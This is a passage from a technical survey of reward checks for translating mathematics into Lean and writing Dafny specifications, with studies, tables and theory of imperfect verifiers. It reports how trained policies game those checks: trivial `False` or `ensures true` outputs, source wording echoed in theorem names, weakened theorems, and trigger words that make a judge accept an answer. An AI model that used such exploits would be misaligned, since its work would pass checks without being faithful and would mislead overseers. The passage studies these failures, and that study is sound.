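A judge that reads a statement as a whole can miss one bad condition among several good ones. *Mathesis* (Yu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with LeanScorer, which makes two model calls. The first lists the conditions and conclusions in the English problem. The second compares each with the Lean code and labels it a match (worth 1), a minor inconsistency (0.5) or a major one (0). It also looks for conditions that appear in only the problem or only the code.

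LeanScorer combines the labels with a formula called the Sugeno integral. Sort the $n$ labels from worst to best, with values $f_1 \le \dots \le f_n$, and let $s_i$ be the set of labels from the $i$-th onward. The score is

$$S = \max_i \min\big(f_i,\ \mu(s_i)\big)$$

where $\mu(s_i)$ is the share of all the parts that $s_i$ contains, reduced for each minor inconsistency in the set and zero if the set contains a major one. Take three matches and one minor inconsistency. The full set of four can score no more than 0.5, because of its worst member. The three matches alone have value 1 and make up 0.75 of the parts, so the score is 0.75, which passes the threshold of 0.6.

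Yu and colleagues intend LeanScorer to strictly penalize any major inconsistency, but the printed formula doesn't. Three matches and one major inconsistency still score 0.75. Unless the software handles this case separately, LeanScorer can pass a statement with a broken condition.

Three experts labeled 98 translations of Chinese college entrance exam problems, and these were used to test LeanScorer and two simpler checks. The published percentages are consistent with 54 correct translations and 44 wrong ones.

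| Check | Correct statements accepted | Wrong statements accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, accepting only if four verdicts agree | 54 of 54 | 20 of 44 |
| Back-translation, accepting only if four verdicts agree | 27 of 54 | 2 of 44 |
| LeanScorer | 48 of 54 | 3 of 44 |

LeanScorer does best overall, though its threshold of 0.6 is the one that worked best on these same 98 statements. When it gives no partial credit and rejects any statement with even a minor inconsistency, precision rises from 94% to 97% but recall falls from 89% to 60%.

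Yu and colleagues' formula for the training reward does not include LeanScorer, although they later describe the training signal as based on it. The formula adds 1 if the statement compiles and 1 if a judge finds it appropriate. Because GRPO ignores the scale of rewards, this sum is equivalent to the average of the two checks. Under that average, the statement `False` can earn more than a weak translator.

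Yet the policy did not collapse, probably because it started from a strong translator, Kimina-Autoformalizer. On miniF2F, 83% of that model's first attempts compile and 61% also pass LeanScorer, so an honest attempt earns about 1.4 points on average, while `False` earns 1. On the harder exam problems, an honest attempt earns only about 0.7 points by the same calculation, so `False` would earn more. But a fine-tuned translator rarely writes `False`, so training has little chance to reinforce it, and a penalty kept the policy close to its starting point.

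Training raised the share of exam problems that compile at the first attempt from 50% to 88%, and the share that also pass LeanScorer from 21% to 45%. On problems from the Putnam university competition, these shares rose from 7% to 31% and from 2% to 9%. About 29% of the compiling Putnam statements passed LeanScorer before and after training, so nearly all the improvement there came from more statements compiling. There is no ablation of the two reward terms.

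A second training stage taught the policy to prefer statements that an automated prover could prove. This could encourage the policy to write easier statements, so experts reviewed translations of 50 exam problems and 50 miniF2F problems, all of which had passed LeanScorer, without knowing which stage had produced each one. Correct translations rose from 35 to 39 for the exam problems and from 45 to 46 for miniF2F, so the review found no sign that the second stage had weakened the statements.

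Before the second stage, 15 of the 50 exam statements that LeanScorer had passed were wrong, compared with 3 of the 51 it accepted in the earlier test, a difference too large to be chance. The earlier test used output from a different translator, which had not trained against a judge. If the reviewed statements were chosen from several attempts per problem, that would also raise the error rate.

### Rewarding accurate self-criticism

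The *ReForm* policy writes a Lean statement, criticizes it, and either accepts it or tries again, within one output. The final statement receives a task reward of 1 if it compiles and CriticLean-14B classifies it as consistent with the source, and 0 otherwise. Each critique receives an auxiliary reward of 1 if Qwen3-235B classifies its diagnosis as correct.

Without the auxiliary reward, the policy could learn to approve every draft. When the first draft is right, the policy is rewarded even if it answers "Correct" without checking. When the draft is wrong, the whole output gets a reward of 0, which doesn't indicate whether the draft or the approval was at fault. The policy gets the auxiliary reward for approving a good draft or rejecting a bad one. But the grader, Qwen3-235B, accepts a quarter of wrong statements, so the policy can still get this reward for approving errors that the grader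 misses.

The algorithm works backward from the end of the output to give each round a return:

$$G_t = \mathrm{clip}(r_t + \gamma\, G_{t+1},\ 0,\ 1)$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward for the critique in round $t$ (or for the final statement), and $\gamma$ is a discount factor of at most 1. A round with a bad critique gets only the discounted return from later rounds. A round with an accurate critique gets a return of 1, even if the final statement fails. Clipping caps the return at 1, so additional rounds can't raise it above that.

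The ablation trained an 8-billion-parameter model and measured how many final statements compile and satisfy Qwen3-235B.

| Training | miniF2F | ProofNet | Putnam | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 87.7% | 65.6% | 57.3% | 46.7% |
| Without the auxiliary reward | 87.7% | 65.6% | 52.1% | 40.0% |
| Without clipping | 84.0% | 59.6% | 48.9% | 26.7% |
| No reinforcement learning | 85.2% | 62.3% | 49.4% | 30.0% |
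| Single draft, no self-criticism | 82.7% | 59.1% | 40.8% | 16.7% |

The auxiliary reward made no difference on the two easier benchmarks. On Putnam's 644 problems, it accounts for 5.2 of the 7.9 points that reinforcement learning added. The AIME difference is two problems out of 30. These scores measure final statements, so they don't directly show whether the critiques became worse without their own reward.

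Clipping mattered more, because without it the policy ended up worse than with no reinforcement learning. *ReForm* attributes this to instability, but incentives may also contribute, since without clipping a policy can increase its reward by adding rounds of criticism.

Even with clipping, a poor first draft does not lower the reward if the critique of it is accurate, and obvious errors are the easiest to diagnose. After reinforcement learning, the share of outputs with two rounds rose from 12.0% to 25.7%, and average length during training grew from 2,300 to 4,800 tokens. *ReForm* interprets these increases as more thorough checking, but they would also occur if the policy had learned to write careless first drafts.

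The paper's sample output shows that extra criticism isn't always sound. The problem asks which $x$ minimizes $x^2 - 14x + 3$. The first draft states that the value at 7 is no greater than the value at any other $x$. According to the critique, this doesn't identify 7 as the minimizer, but that is what the inequality means. The second draft adds that no other $x$ gives the same minimum, which is reasonable but doesn't correct the supposed error.

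Human reviewers also checked the trained policy's output on two of the benchmarks.

| Who scored the 8-billion-parameter policy | miniF2F | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 86.1% | 69.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 87.7% | 65.6% |
| CriticLean-14B, the training judge | 92.2% | 69.4% |

If the policy had learned to exploit its training judge, CriticLean-14B, the judge's scores for it should be well above the human reviewers' scores. They are six points higher on miniF2F and no higher on ProofNet. Switching the judge from Qwen3-235B to CriticLean-14B raises the policy's score on both benchmarks, but it raises the score of the strongest competing model of the same size by more. On Putnam, however, the switch raises the policy's score by 2.3 points and lowers the competitor's by 2.1. CriticLean-14B supplied the training reward, so it isn't independent, although *ReForm* calls it an independent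 judge and presents the wider lead as further support. Slight overfitting to CriticLean-14B would also widen the lead.

### Translating back into English

If a Lean statement has the same meaning as its source, a good translation back into English should resemble the source. *Lean Workbook* used this idea to filter data, and *Improving Lean4 Autoformalization via Cycle Consistency Fine-tuning* (Shebzukhov, 2026) turned it into a reward. A small policy, Qwen3.5-2B, writes the Lean statement, and a second model with fixed weights translates it back. A sentence-embedding model converts both English texts into vectors, and the reward is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical texts. The reward does not use a compiler or a judge.

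A policy can score well on this test with an unfaithful formalization, because the back-translator reads the whole text, including parts that don't affect what the theorem states. The policy can copy the source's wording into names, or write English instead of Lean. It can also make a small mathematical error that barely changes the English back-translation.

All three appear in the examples that Shebzukhov published. In the following pairs, the theorem after reinforcement learning differs from the one before only in its name and, in the last pair, two header lines.

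| Name before | Name after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| `prove` | `prove_for_every_nonnegative_integer_k` | 0.718 | 1.000 |
| `Nat.choose_sum` | `sum_of_binomial_coefficients` | 0.311 | 0.923 |
| `prove` | `no_sequence_of_compact_sets_of_rational_numbers` | 0.205 | 0.832 |

With the old names, the back-translator had just returned the Lean code. The English-like names led it to write English, and in the first example it reproduced the source almost word for word. Shebzukhov identifies such echoing as reward hacking but describes the new names more favorably, saying they help the back-translator recover the original. In these pairs, all of the gain comes from text that doesn't affect the mathematics.

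Some high-scoring statements are also wrong. One Putnam problem is to prove that $1 - a/b - c/d > 1/1983^3$ for positive integers with $a/b + c/d < 1$. The policy declared the variables as natural numbers, for which Lean's division rounds down. Both fractions and the right-hand side therefore become 0, and the theorem reduces to $1 > 0$. This statement scored 0.988. Another problem is to find the smallest integer with a certain property. The policy gave the answer as 1993 instead of 3987, but the statement scored 0.937.

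The policy also translated a theorem that the area of a right triangle with integer sides is never a perfect square. It wrote the area as `1/2 * a * b` with integer variables. Lean uses integer division for `1/2` and gets 0, so the area is always 0, which is a perfect square, and the theorem is false. The translation scored 0.952. The reference translation has the same mistake. It comes from FineLeanCorpus, a dataset that *CriticLean* built by filtering statements with the compiler and its trained critic.

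The reward can give high scores to plain English. In the published examples, a 9-billion-parameter model with only supervised training wrote mathematical reasoning in English instead of Lean and scored up to 0.90. It averaged 0.585 on held-out problems, compared with 0.513 for a 2-billion-parameter model that had the same kind of training and did write Lean. In the results section, Shebzukhov nevertheless presents the higher score as the expected benefit of a larger model.

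Reinforcement learning raised the smaller model's average from 0.513 to 0.669 on held-out problems and from 0.422 to 0.561 on Putnam. The examples are hand-picked, so they can't show how much of the gain came from naming. The trained policy still wrote Lean in every example, perhaps because it started from a fine-tuned translator, trained for only 323 updates and was penalized for drifting. Shebzukhov proposes adding the compiler to the reward, which would exclude plain English but not descriptive names, since those would still compile. Replacing every name with a neutral label before translating back should remove the advantage of descriptive names.

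In the test by Yu and colleagues, back-translation was instead too strict. It rejected half of the correct statements and accepted almost no wrong ones. A language model compared the original English text with the back-translated one, and no policy had been trained to pass the check.

### Combining back-translation with a reference

*NL2Lean* (Fang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) combines back-translation with three other signals in a system called ReLean. One is whether the statement compiles. The other two compare the statement with a reference translation by counting the edits needed to turn one into the other and measuring how many of the reference's subexpressions appear in the same order.

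For each signal, the team trained a separate model to predict which of two statements would score higher. These models were right 73% to 89% of the time, with the back-translation model the least accurate. These percentages measure agreement with the signal, not with the meaning of the source. The team replaced even the compiler's exact verdict with a model that is right about 80% of the time. The team found that training improved more steadily with these models than with the raw signals.

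The ablation trained the policy on each signal alone. The table gives the share of statements that compile and, after the slash, the share that also pass a back-translation check.

| Reward | Lean Workbook | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|
| None (supervised training only) | 15.9% / 14.7% | 11.2% / 9.8% |
| Back-translation | 17.3% / 16.8% | 17.1% / 15.3% |
| Shared subexpressions | 20.1% / 18.5% | 15.6% / 14.8% |
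| Compiling | 19.3% / 15.6% | 18.9% / 14.3% |
| Few edits from the reference | 24.9% / 24.6% | 17.8% / 17.5% |
| All four | 28.3% / 26.6% | 23.1% / 19.2% |

Rewarding compilation alone did not cause the collapse seen in *FormaRL*, although the share of compiling statements that passed the meaning check fell from 92% to 81% on *Lean Workbook*. The policy started as a fine-tuned translator, and training penalized it for drifting from that starting point. The model that predicted compilation was also trained on that translator's output, which probably contained few statements like `False`, so the model may not have rated such statements highly.

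Edit distance was the best single signal, which suggests that even a crude comparison with a reference is valuable. But replacing `≤` with `<` is a tiny edit that can change a theorem's meaning, while a correct statement in a different style may need many edits to match the reference. The human evaluation used only 50 problems, too few to confirm a lead of four to five points over the best competing model.

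### Proving two statements equivalent

An equivalence proof compares two statements by meaning instead of wording. *AIPROVER* (Jana, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy to translate a theorem and its proof into Lean. It scores the theorem by having Lean's automated tactics try to prove the translated statement from the reference statement, and the reference from the translation. If both attempts succeed, the two statements are logically equivalent, even if their variable names or ordering differ.

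Suppose the reference covers every integer greater than 2. A version that covers only integers greater than 10 follows from the reference but doesn't imply it, so it is weaker. A version that covers all integers implies the reference but may not follow from it, so it is stronger and possibly false. Showing implication in only one direction earns half the credit for meaning, whichever direction it is.

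| Result | Neither direction | One direction | Both directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean accepts the file, proof incomplete | 0.15 | 0.325 | 0.50 |
| Lean accepts the file, proof complete | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 to 1.00 |

A file that Lean rejects earns 0.05, and a missing answer earns 0. A proof counts as incomplete if it uses `sorry` or adds an axiom. The last 0.10 depends on how close the proof's length is to the reference proof's. These partial rewards produce a training signal even in groups where no attempt fully succeeds.

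A complete proof of a weaker theorem earns 0.60, while the exact theorem with an unfinished proof earns 0.50, even though Jana and colleagues want a matching theorem to count for more than a complete proof. A policy that can't prove a theorem therefore earns more by weakening it and proving the weaker version. Because `True` follows from any reference, it would also earn 0.60 unless the search requires the proof to make real use of the reference.

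The problem is general, because any true theorem follows logically from any other. A powerful prover could ignore the reference and prove the new theorem from scratch. The test is informative only because its tactics are too weak to do that. But weak tactics will also fail on some equivalent pairs, so a failed attempt doesn't show that the statements differ.

The published results show no sign that weakening became common. The final training stages raised the share of test problems with at least one compiling answer in four attempts from 84.4% to 94.8%. The share with a compiling answer that was also faithful rose from 28.7% to 39.0%, a proportionally larger increase. These stages changed several things at once, so the gain can't be credited to the equivalence check alone.

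The check needs a reference because Lean can't process English. About 18,800 of the training problems come from Lean libraries and have one. Roughly 39,400 others come from the library of Mizar, an older proof system, and have no Lean version. For these, a teacher model wrote translations, which had to compile and pass a semantic check. The 771 test problems have no Lean reference either, so two language models each compare the Lean answer with the original formal statement, and an English version of the answer with the English source. An answer counts as faithful only if all four comparisons succeed.

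A reference can also be wrong, as the ProofNet errors show, and the check then penalizes a correct translation. In AIProver's library data, a coding agent wrote the English from existing Lean, and CriticLean's critic checked the result. An equivalence proof does not detect errors in that English. There is also no program to run on test inputs, as there is for a Dafny specification.

### Requirements, costs and blind spots

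| Check | What it needs | Main cost | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| General judge | A capable language model | One model call, or several if verdicts must agree | Subtle changes to conditions; 17% to 51% of wrong statements in the *ReForm* test |
| Trained critic (*CriticLean*) | Thousands of expert-labeled pairs | Labeling and training, then one call to a smaller model | About a third of wrong statements in the same test |
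| Part-by-part scoring (Yu and colleagues) | A capable language model | Two model calls | Few errors from an ordinary translator, but many more from a trained policy |
| Reward for self-criticism (*ReForm*) | A policy that can criticize drafts, and a judge for the critiques | One call per critique and outputs about twice as long | Errors that the judge also misses |
| Back-translation with text similarity (Shebzukhov) | A back-translator and an embedding model | One translation per statement | Source wording hidden in names, plain English, wrong numbers, integer division |
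| Edit distance (Fang and colleagues) | A trusted Lean reference | Almost nothing to compute | Small edits that change the meaning; it also penalizes correct rewordings |
| Equivalence proof (Jana and colleagues) | A trusted Lean reference | Two proof searches | Errors in the reference or its English; it also rejects equivalent statements that its tactics can't connect |

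## What theory says about checks that make mistakes

Every check of meaning described so far accepts some wrong statements and rejects some correct ones. The harm depends on how often the policy is right to begin with and whether it can learn to cause these errors.

### The pass rate of a fallible check

Suppose a share $q$ of the policy's outputs is correct. The check accepts a share $r$ of the correct outputs (its recall) and rejects a share $s$ of the wrong ones (its specificity). The correct outputs that pass make up $rq$ of the total, and the wrong ones that pass make up $(1-s)(1-q)$. Adding the two gives the pass rate that the training system observes:

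$$(1-s) + (r+s-1)\,q$$

A policy that is never right still passes at rate $1-s$. The factor $r+s-1$ determines how fast the pass rate climbs as the policy improves.

Huang and colleagues measured $r = 0.768$ and $s = 0.935$ for their training judge on ProofNet, which gives a pass rate of $0.065 + 0.703q$.

| Outputs that are correct | Outputs that pass | Rewards that go to correct outputs |
|---|---|---|
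| 2% | 7.9% | 19% |
| 10% | 13.5% | 57% |
| 50% | 41.7% | 92% |

When 2% of outputs are correct, about one reward in five goes to a correct output, compared with about nine in ten when 50% are correct. Below the break-even point of 7.8%, most rewards go to wrong outputs.

The same judge is therefore much less useful at the start of training than later. When the policy is right 2% of the time and only one output in a group of four passes, that output is wrong about 81% of the time, yet it gets the largest possible advantage. Training can still work, because a correct output is about twelve times as likely to pass as a wrong one. No single mistake gets much reinforcement if the false rewards are spread over many unrelated mistakes, but if they all go to one habit, that habit gets about four fifths of the reward.

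Running the compiler first helps because it removes outputs that cannot be correct before they reach the judge. Suppose 4% of outputs compile and half of those are faithful. Then only 2% of all outputs are correct, but 50% of those that reach the judge are, and nine in ten rewards go to correct outputs. The benefit disappears if most of what compiles is trivial. Fine-tuning the policy on a few correct translations beforehand also raises $q$. Huang and colleagues did this for a model that was too weak to learn otherwise. It makes the early rewards more frequent and, according to the formula, also more accurate.

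### Picking one output from eight

The Qwen judge's specificity on ProofNet is 79.7%, meaning it rejects that share of wrong outputs. If a system samples eight outputs and keeps one that passes, and all eight are wrong, the judge has only about a 16% chance ($0.797^8$) of rejecting them all, assuming its errors are independent.

Now suppose that each output is correct with probability 2%, that the judge has its measured recall of 78.6%, and that the system keeps the first output that passes. About 21% of problems end with an accepted output after one attempt, and about 86% after up to eight. In both cases, only about 7% of the accepted outputs are correct. Extra attempts find a few more correct answers, but they mainly give the judge more chances to accept a wrong one. With eight attempts, a benchmark scored this way would report 86% of problems solved when only about 6% were.

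Independence is the pessimistic assumption. A judge whose errors always coincided across all eight outputs would still reject the whole set 79.7% of the time. Real checks probably fall between these two cases. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of imperfect rewards, cites a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's failures on eight answers to the same question, though part of that may reflect the question's difficulty.

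Some judges give a score instead of a verdict, and the user sets the threshold for acceptance. The ROC curve of such a judge plots its recall against its false acceptance rate as the threshold moves. In *ROC-N-Reroll*, Dorner et al. (2026) proved that the shape of this curve determines the accuracy of picking from many samples. They also showed that results with few samples cannot, in general, predict results with many, so a judge that looks adequate with two samples per problem may do poorly with a hundred.

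### Random errors slow the learning

An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the output is correct. If the errors in the example are random, every wrong output has a 6.5% chance of passing and every correct one has a 76.8% chance. The signal is weaker than a perfect check's, but any correct output still receives more reward on average than any wrong one, so the policy with the highest pass rate is the one that is always correct.

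Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this does to GRPO. They write $J$ for $r+s-1$, a quantity statisticians call Youden's index. The average advantage of a correct output exceeds that of a wrong one by $J/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the observed rewards. In a simplified model with one prompt and two kinds of output, the success rate then changes at the speed

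$$\frac{dq}{dt} = \eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,q^2(1-q)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. If $J$ is positive, the policy improves until it is always right. If $J$ is zero, it drifts, and if $J$ is negative, it learns to be wrong. The team trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python tasks with deliberately corrupted rewards, and the direction of learning reversed where the model predicts, at $J = 0$.

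For the judge in the example, $J$ is 0.703. By the formula, learning is about 2.7 times slower than with a perfect check when the policy is right 2% of the time, and 1.4 times slower when it is right 50% of the time. The factor $q^2$ affects the speed of learning far more. Even with a perfect check, a policy that is rarely right learns very slowly, and one that is never right doesn't learn at all, because it produces nothing correct to reinforce.

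Rad and colleagues conclude that noise changes the speed of learning but not its final result, which holds only under their theoretical model's assumptions. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) shows that if training also penalizes drift from the starting model, a weaker reward signal offsets less of the penalty, and the policy settles at a lower level of performance. In *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, small models trained on school arithmetic with random reward errors kept performing worse than those trained on clean rewards, even with many more attempts per prompt.

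The two kinds of error are also not equally harmful. Gupta and Joshi report that when Rad and colleagues held $J$ at 0.3, the model reached 16.0% with mostly false rejections and 14.6% with mostly false acceptances, compared with 20.8% on clean rewards. This may be because, under the formula, false acceptances account for most of the variation in the reward when correct outputs are rare, which raises $\sigma$ and shrinks the advantage gap.

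### Systematic errors can be learned

An error is systematic if it depends on some property of the output, such as a phrase or a format. The policy can then learn to produce outputs with that property, and the check's measured specificity no longer holds during training. For example, the *FormaRL* policy trained without a compiler learned to produce English-like paraphrases that the check wrongly accepted.

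Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this on decimal arithmetic, where a program can compute every right answer, so they could insert chosen errors and still measure the true success rate. With an accurate check, their models improved from about 20% correct to about 90%. Random errors and most systematic false rejections only delayed this improvement. When the check rejected every answer in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese, and the other added repetitive words that caused errors in the language detector.

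Systematic false acceptances did lasting damage. In one run reported by Gupta and Joshi, any answer containing the word "Certainly" passed. The model learned to open with that word and continued to reason properly, but once every output passed, it had nothing left to learn from, and accuracy stalled at 64.3%. When the trigger was "python", the model began writing code-like text and inventing the result, and accuracy fell to 0.6%.

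To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues measured how outputs containing a trigger compare with the rest of their group under the true reward. A common trigger leads to collapse if it accompanies worse answers and to a plateau if it accompanies better ones. The initial error rate predicts the outcome poorly. In another experiment, the check accepted wrong answers within a band around the right one. Removing the half of the band on one side reduced false acceptances at the start, but the policy ended up worse, probably because the remaining errors all pushed it in the same direction.

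Rare triggers that went with worse answers tended to die out in these experiments, which seems to conflict with *FormaRL*, where `False` took over. The difference is probably due to how often correct answers earned reward. The arithmetic models were right a fifth of the time, so correct answers competed with the trigger from the first step. The Lean policy almost never wrote a correct statement for ProofNet, so `False` had little competition.

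The trigger can also arise without anyone planting it. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which a policy trained against an ordinary yes-or-no judge on mathematics problems. Five of the ten runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

### Correcting for known error rates

If the error rates are known, one can try to subtract their effect. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats the check as a noisy channel that turns a true reward into an observed one, with separate rates for false acceptances and false rejections. In its example of a false rejection, a rule-based checker marks 12/36 wrong because the answer key has 1/3.

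They propose two corrections. The backward correction replaces the observed reward with one whose average matches the reward a perfect check would give. For the judge with $r = 0.768$ and $s = 0.935$, a pass would count as $0.935/0.703 = 1.33$ and a failure as $-0.065/0.703 = -0.09$. A correct output then averages 1 and a wrong one averages 0. The method needs both error rates, and its values become large and erratic as $J$ approaches zero.

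The forward correction needs only the rate of false rejections. The judge rejects 23.2% of correct outputs, so each pass can get a weight of $+0.232$ and each failure a weight of $-0.768$. Correct outputs then average zero, whatever the rate of false acceptances, while wrong outputs average $-0.703$. Lowering the probability of only the wrong outputs raises the probability of the correct ones. Either correction has to come after GRPO normalizes the rewards, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation would otherwise cancel it.

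According to Gupta and Joshi, Cai and colleagues estimated the rate of false rejections during training by having a small model recheck about a tenth of the rejected answers. When they made the check reject correct answers in certain formats, the forward correction reached a score of 31.2, compared with 20.4 without it. With real checkers, the gain over the plain rule-based reward was 1.2 to 2.8 points. Egashira and colleagues argue that the correction amounts to changing the learning rate. This fits the theory, since random errors mainly scale the signal down.

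Both corrections assume that the chance of an error depends only on whether the output is correct. Reward hacking violates this assumption because the policy moves toward the wrong outputs that the check accepts most often. Suppose the policy finds an exploit that passes three times in four. The backward correction, still set for a false-acceptance rate of 6.5%, would give the exploit an average reward of about 0.97, nearly the value of a correct translation. Gupta and Joshi found no test of either correction against an exploit that a policy could learn. They do cite a related problem in which answer keys were corrupted by the model's own typical mistakes, and the forward correction did not help even when it had the true error rates.

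### When a proxy cannot be hacked

Skalse and colleagues call a proxy reward hackable if it can rise while the true reward falls. Their main theorem concerns sets of policies that contain an open set, which roughly means that each of a policy's probabilities can vary a little, independently of the others. On such a set, a proxy is unhackable only if one of the two rewards is constant or both rank all the policies identically.

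A small example shows how demanding this is. Suppose a policy that translates one sentence has three possible outputs: a correct one that passes the check 77% of the time, and two wrong ones, X and Y, that pass 6% and 7% of the time. If the policy writes the correct output 1% of the time and X otherwise, its pass rate is 6.7%. Switching to always writing Y raises the pass rate to 7%, but the policy then never writes the correct output. The check is therefore hackable, even though the correct output passes at least eleven times as often as either wrong one.

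In this setting, the check is unhackable only if all wrong outputs pass at the same rate and all correct outputs pass at a single higher rate. This is the random-error assumption with a positive $J$, and no real judge satisfies it exactly.

But the policy with the highest pass rate in the example always writes the correct translation, so a long enough training run could still produce a policy that translates correctly. This check would not count as hackable under the looser definition in *Correlated Proxies*, which compares the best policy for the proxy with the starting policy. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward need not lead to hacking, and they consider their definition arguably too strict.

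The theorem also assumes a finite number of states and a reward that depends only on the current state and action. It still applies to the set of policies that score nearly the maximum on the proxy, and to the set of nearly deterministic policies, because both contain open sets. If the set of policies is finite, however, an unhackable proxy that differs meaningfully from the true reward always exists. A language model fits neither case neatly. It can represent infinitely many policies, but even billions of parameters are too few to vary the probability of every possible continuation independently. For infinite sets of this kind, the paper gives examples where such a proxy exists and examples where none does, but no general rule.

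### Whether faithful translation can be automated at all

In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (October 2026), Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen make the more sweeping claim that faithful translation into a formal language is harder than any computational problem. Their proof concerns texts that define an object without establishing that it exists.

Bastounis and colleagues give the example of a textbook that lists polynomials with integer coefficients and picks one, $p(n, x_1, \dots, x_k)$. The textbook defines $N$ as the least natural number $n$ for which $p = 0$ has no solution in natural numbers $x_1, \dots, x_k$. It then sets $t = 1/(N+1)$ and states that $(t+1)^2 = t^2 + 2t + 1$. The algebra is trivial, but $t$ is defined only if $N$ exists. If $N$ doesn't exist, they say, a faithful translator must decline to translate.

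They prove that for $k \ge 9$ no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial on the list, whether $N$ exists. This holds even for algorithms that can use an oracle for the halting problem, an imaginary device that can tell whether any program will stop. The oracle could settle each value of $n$, so trying 0, 1, 2 and so on would eventually find $N$ if it exists, but the search would never end if it doesn't. Definitions that alternate "for every" and "there exists" more times can require ever stronger oracles. "Harder than any computational problem" means that no fixed level of this hierarchy of oracles is enough for all such definitions. The claim applies to a translator that must always respond, either with a faithful translation or with a correct statement that none exists.

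Lean's compiler does not catch the problem. If $p = x_1 + x_2 - n$, every $n$ has the solution $x_1 = n$, $x_2 = 0$, so $N$ does not exist. But Mathlib's `sInf`, which gives the least element of a set of natural numbers, returns 0 when the set is empty. A translation that uses `sInf` gets $N = 0$ and $t = 1$, and Lean accepts the theorem with a complete proof.

The result rules out a perfect translator for every possible text. It doesn't show how often hard cases occur, and many cases are easy, including the one just given. The result also doesn't apply to a translator that may answer "don't know", and a training system can drop problems that nobody can settle. An imperfect check still gives a useful reward signal if $J$ is positive and the policy can't learn to cause the errors.

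The practical failures in the paper have little to do with undecidability. Bastounis and colleagues compared the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up. In one lemma, the written estimate uses four extra derivatives and the closest Lean estimate uses five. They do not dispute the theorem that Lean verified, but they argue that verifying it does not verify each step of the written argument. When they asked GPT-6 Astra to look for discrepancies in that lemma, it found this one in under four minutes, so a language model can be a useful check on ordinary mathematics, at least when someone tells it where to look.

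Meta's 2026 attempt to translate 26 textbooks into Lean is less encouraging. Other AI models did most of the checking for faithfulness. One Lean user examined a book for which Meta reported 56% of the target statements as formalized, and could not find any formalized statement without a fatal error.

To close the `sInf` loophole, a reward could require a proof that the set is not empty. It would then reject some legitimate translations because the system can't find that proof. This tradeoff may be worthwhile, since in experiments by Egashira and colleagues, false rejections mostly delayed learning, while learnable false acceptances could destroy it.

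## Experiments on writing program specifications

A policy that writes the specification also decides how much the verifier has to prove, and it can choose to leave nothing to prove.

```
method Double(x: int) returns (y: int)
  ensures true
{
  y := 2 * x;
}

method Caller() {
  var z := Double(3);
  assert z == 6;
}
```

Dafny verifies `Double` immediately because `true` needs no proof. In `Caller`, Dafny relies only on the specification of `Double`, so it can't prove that `z` is 6 and rejects the assertion. With `ensures y == 2 * x`, both methods verify. A policy can also make verification trivial with `requires false`, which forbids every call, or with a disguised form of `true`, such as `ensures y > 0 || true`.

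Verification accepts all of these, so researchers have also based rewards on a reference specification, a set of known wrong outputs, or tests that run the specification itself.

### Comparison with a reference specification

In *Re:Form*, Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models of five sizes to add preconditions, postconditions and loop invariants to unannotated Dafny programs. (*ReForm*, without the colon, is a different paper, on translating mathematics into Lean.) Most of the programs are translations from Python, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the reference specifications. The team fine-tuned each model on about 3,000 examples, trained it with GRPO on another 4,500, and tested it on 512 held-out programs.

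The team began with a syntax reward for output that compiles and a verification reward for output that Dafny verifies. They noticed that the policy earned the verification reward with weak specifications, so they added what they call a subset reward. A specification earns it by being at least as strong as the reference, which Dafny tests by trying to prove two implications:

$$\mathrm{Pre}_{\mathrm{ref}} \Rightarrow \mathrm{Pre}_{\mathrm{new}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{Pre}_{\mathrm{ref}} \Rightarrow (\mathrm{Post}_{\mathrm{new}} \Rightarrow \mathrm{Post}_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

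The new precondition must allow every input that the reference allows, so `requires false` fails. For those inputs, the new postcondition must imply the reference postcondition, so `ensures true` fails unless the reference is trivial too. However, `ensures false` meets both requirements because false implies everything. Only verification rules it out, since no program that returns a result can satisfy it.

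In the table, the first figure is the share of outputs that verify, and the second is the share that are at least as strong as the reference.

| Model size | Fine-tuning only | Syntax and verification rewards | Subset reward added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 33.6% / 18.0% | 92.8% / 20.7% | 65.8% / 30.1% |
| 1.5B | 41.6% / 22.1% | 86.0% / 27.0% | 72.4% / 40.4% |
| 3B | 48.0% / 26.6% | 85.2% / 30.7% | 75.0% / 44.7% |
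| 7B | 53.3% / 27.9% | 89.1% / 30.7% | 78.1% / 49.8% |
| 14B | 62.9% / 34.2% | 92.6% / 37.3% | 85.9% / 55.3% |

When only syntax and verification were rewarded, the policies mostly learned to pass the verifier. The smallest model's verification rate nearly tripled, but its share of strong specifications rose by less than three percentage points. Adding the subset reward lowered the verification rate at every model size but produced far more strong specifications.

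Yan and colleagues report that the share of strong specifications kept falling during training with the verification reward, but in their results table, all five models end slightly above the fine-tuned models they started from. Both can be true if the share first rose and then fell, or if the table uses an earlier checkpoint.

The weakening is clearer among specifications that verify. If only these can count as strong, 52% to 55% of the fine-tuned models' verified specifications were at least as strong as the reference. That share fell to between 22% and 40% under the verification reward and was 46% to 64% under the subset reward. Some of the drop could come from harder programs verifying for the first time with modest specifications. But that can't explain all of it, because at 3B the verification reward raised verified output by 37 percentage points and strong output by only 4, while the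 subset reward raised them by 27 and 18.

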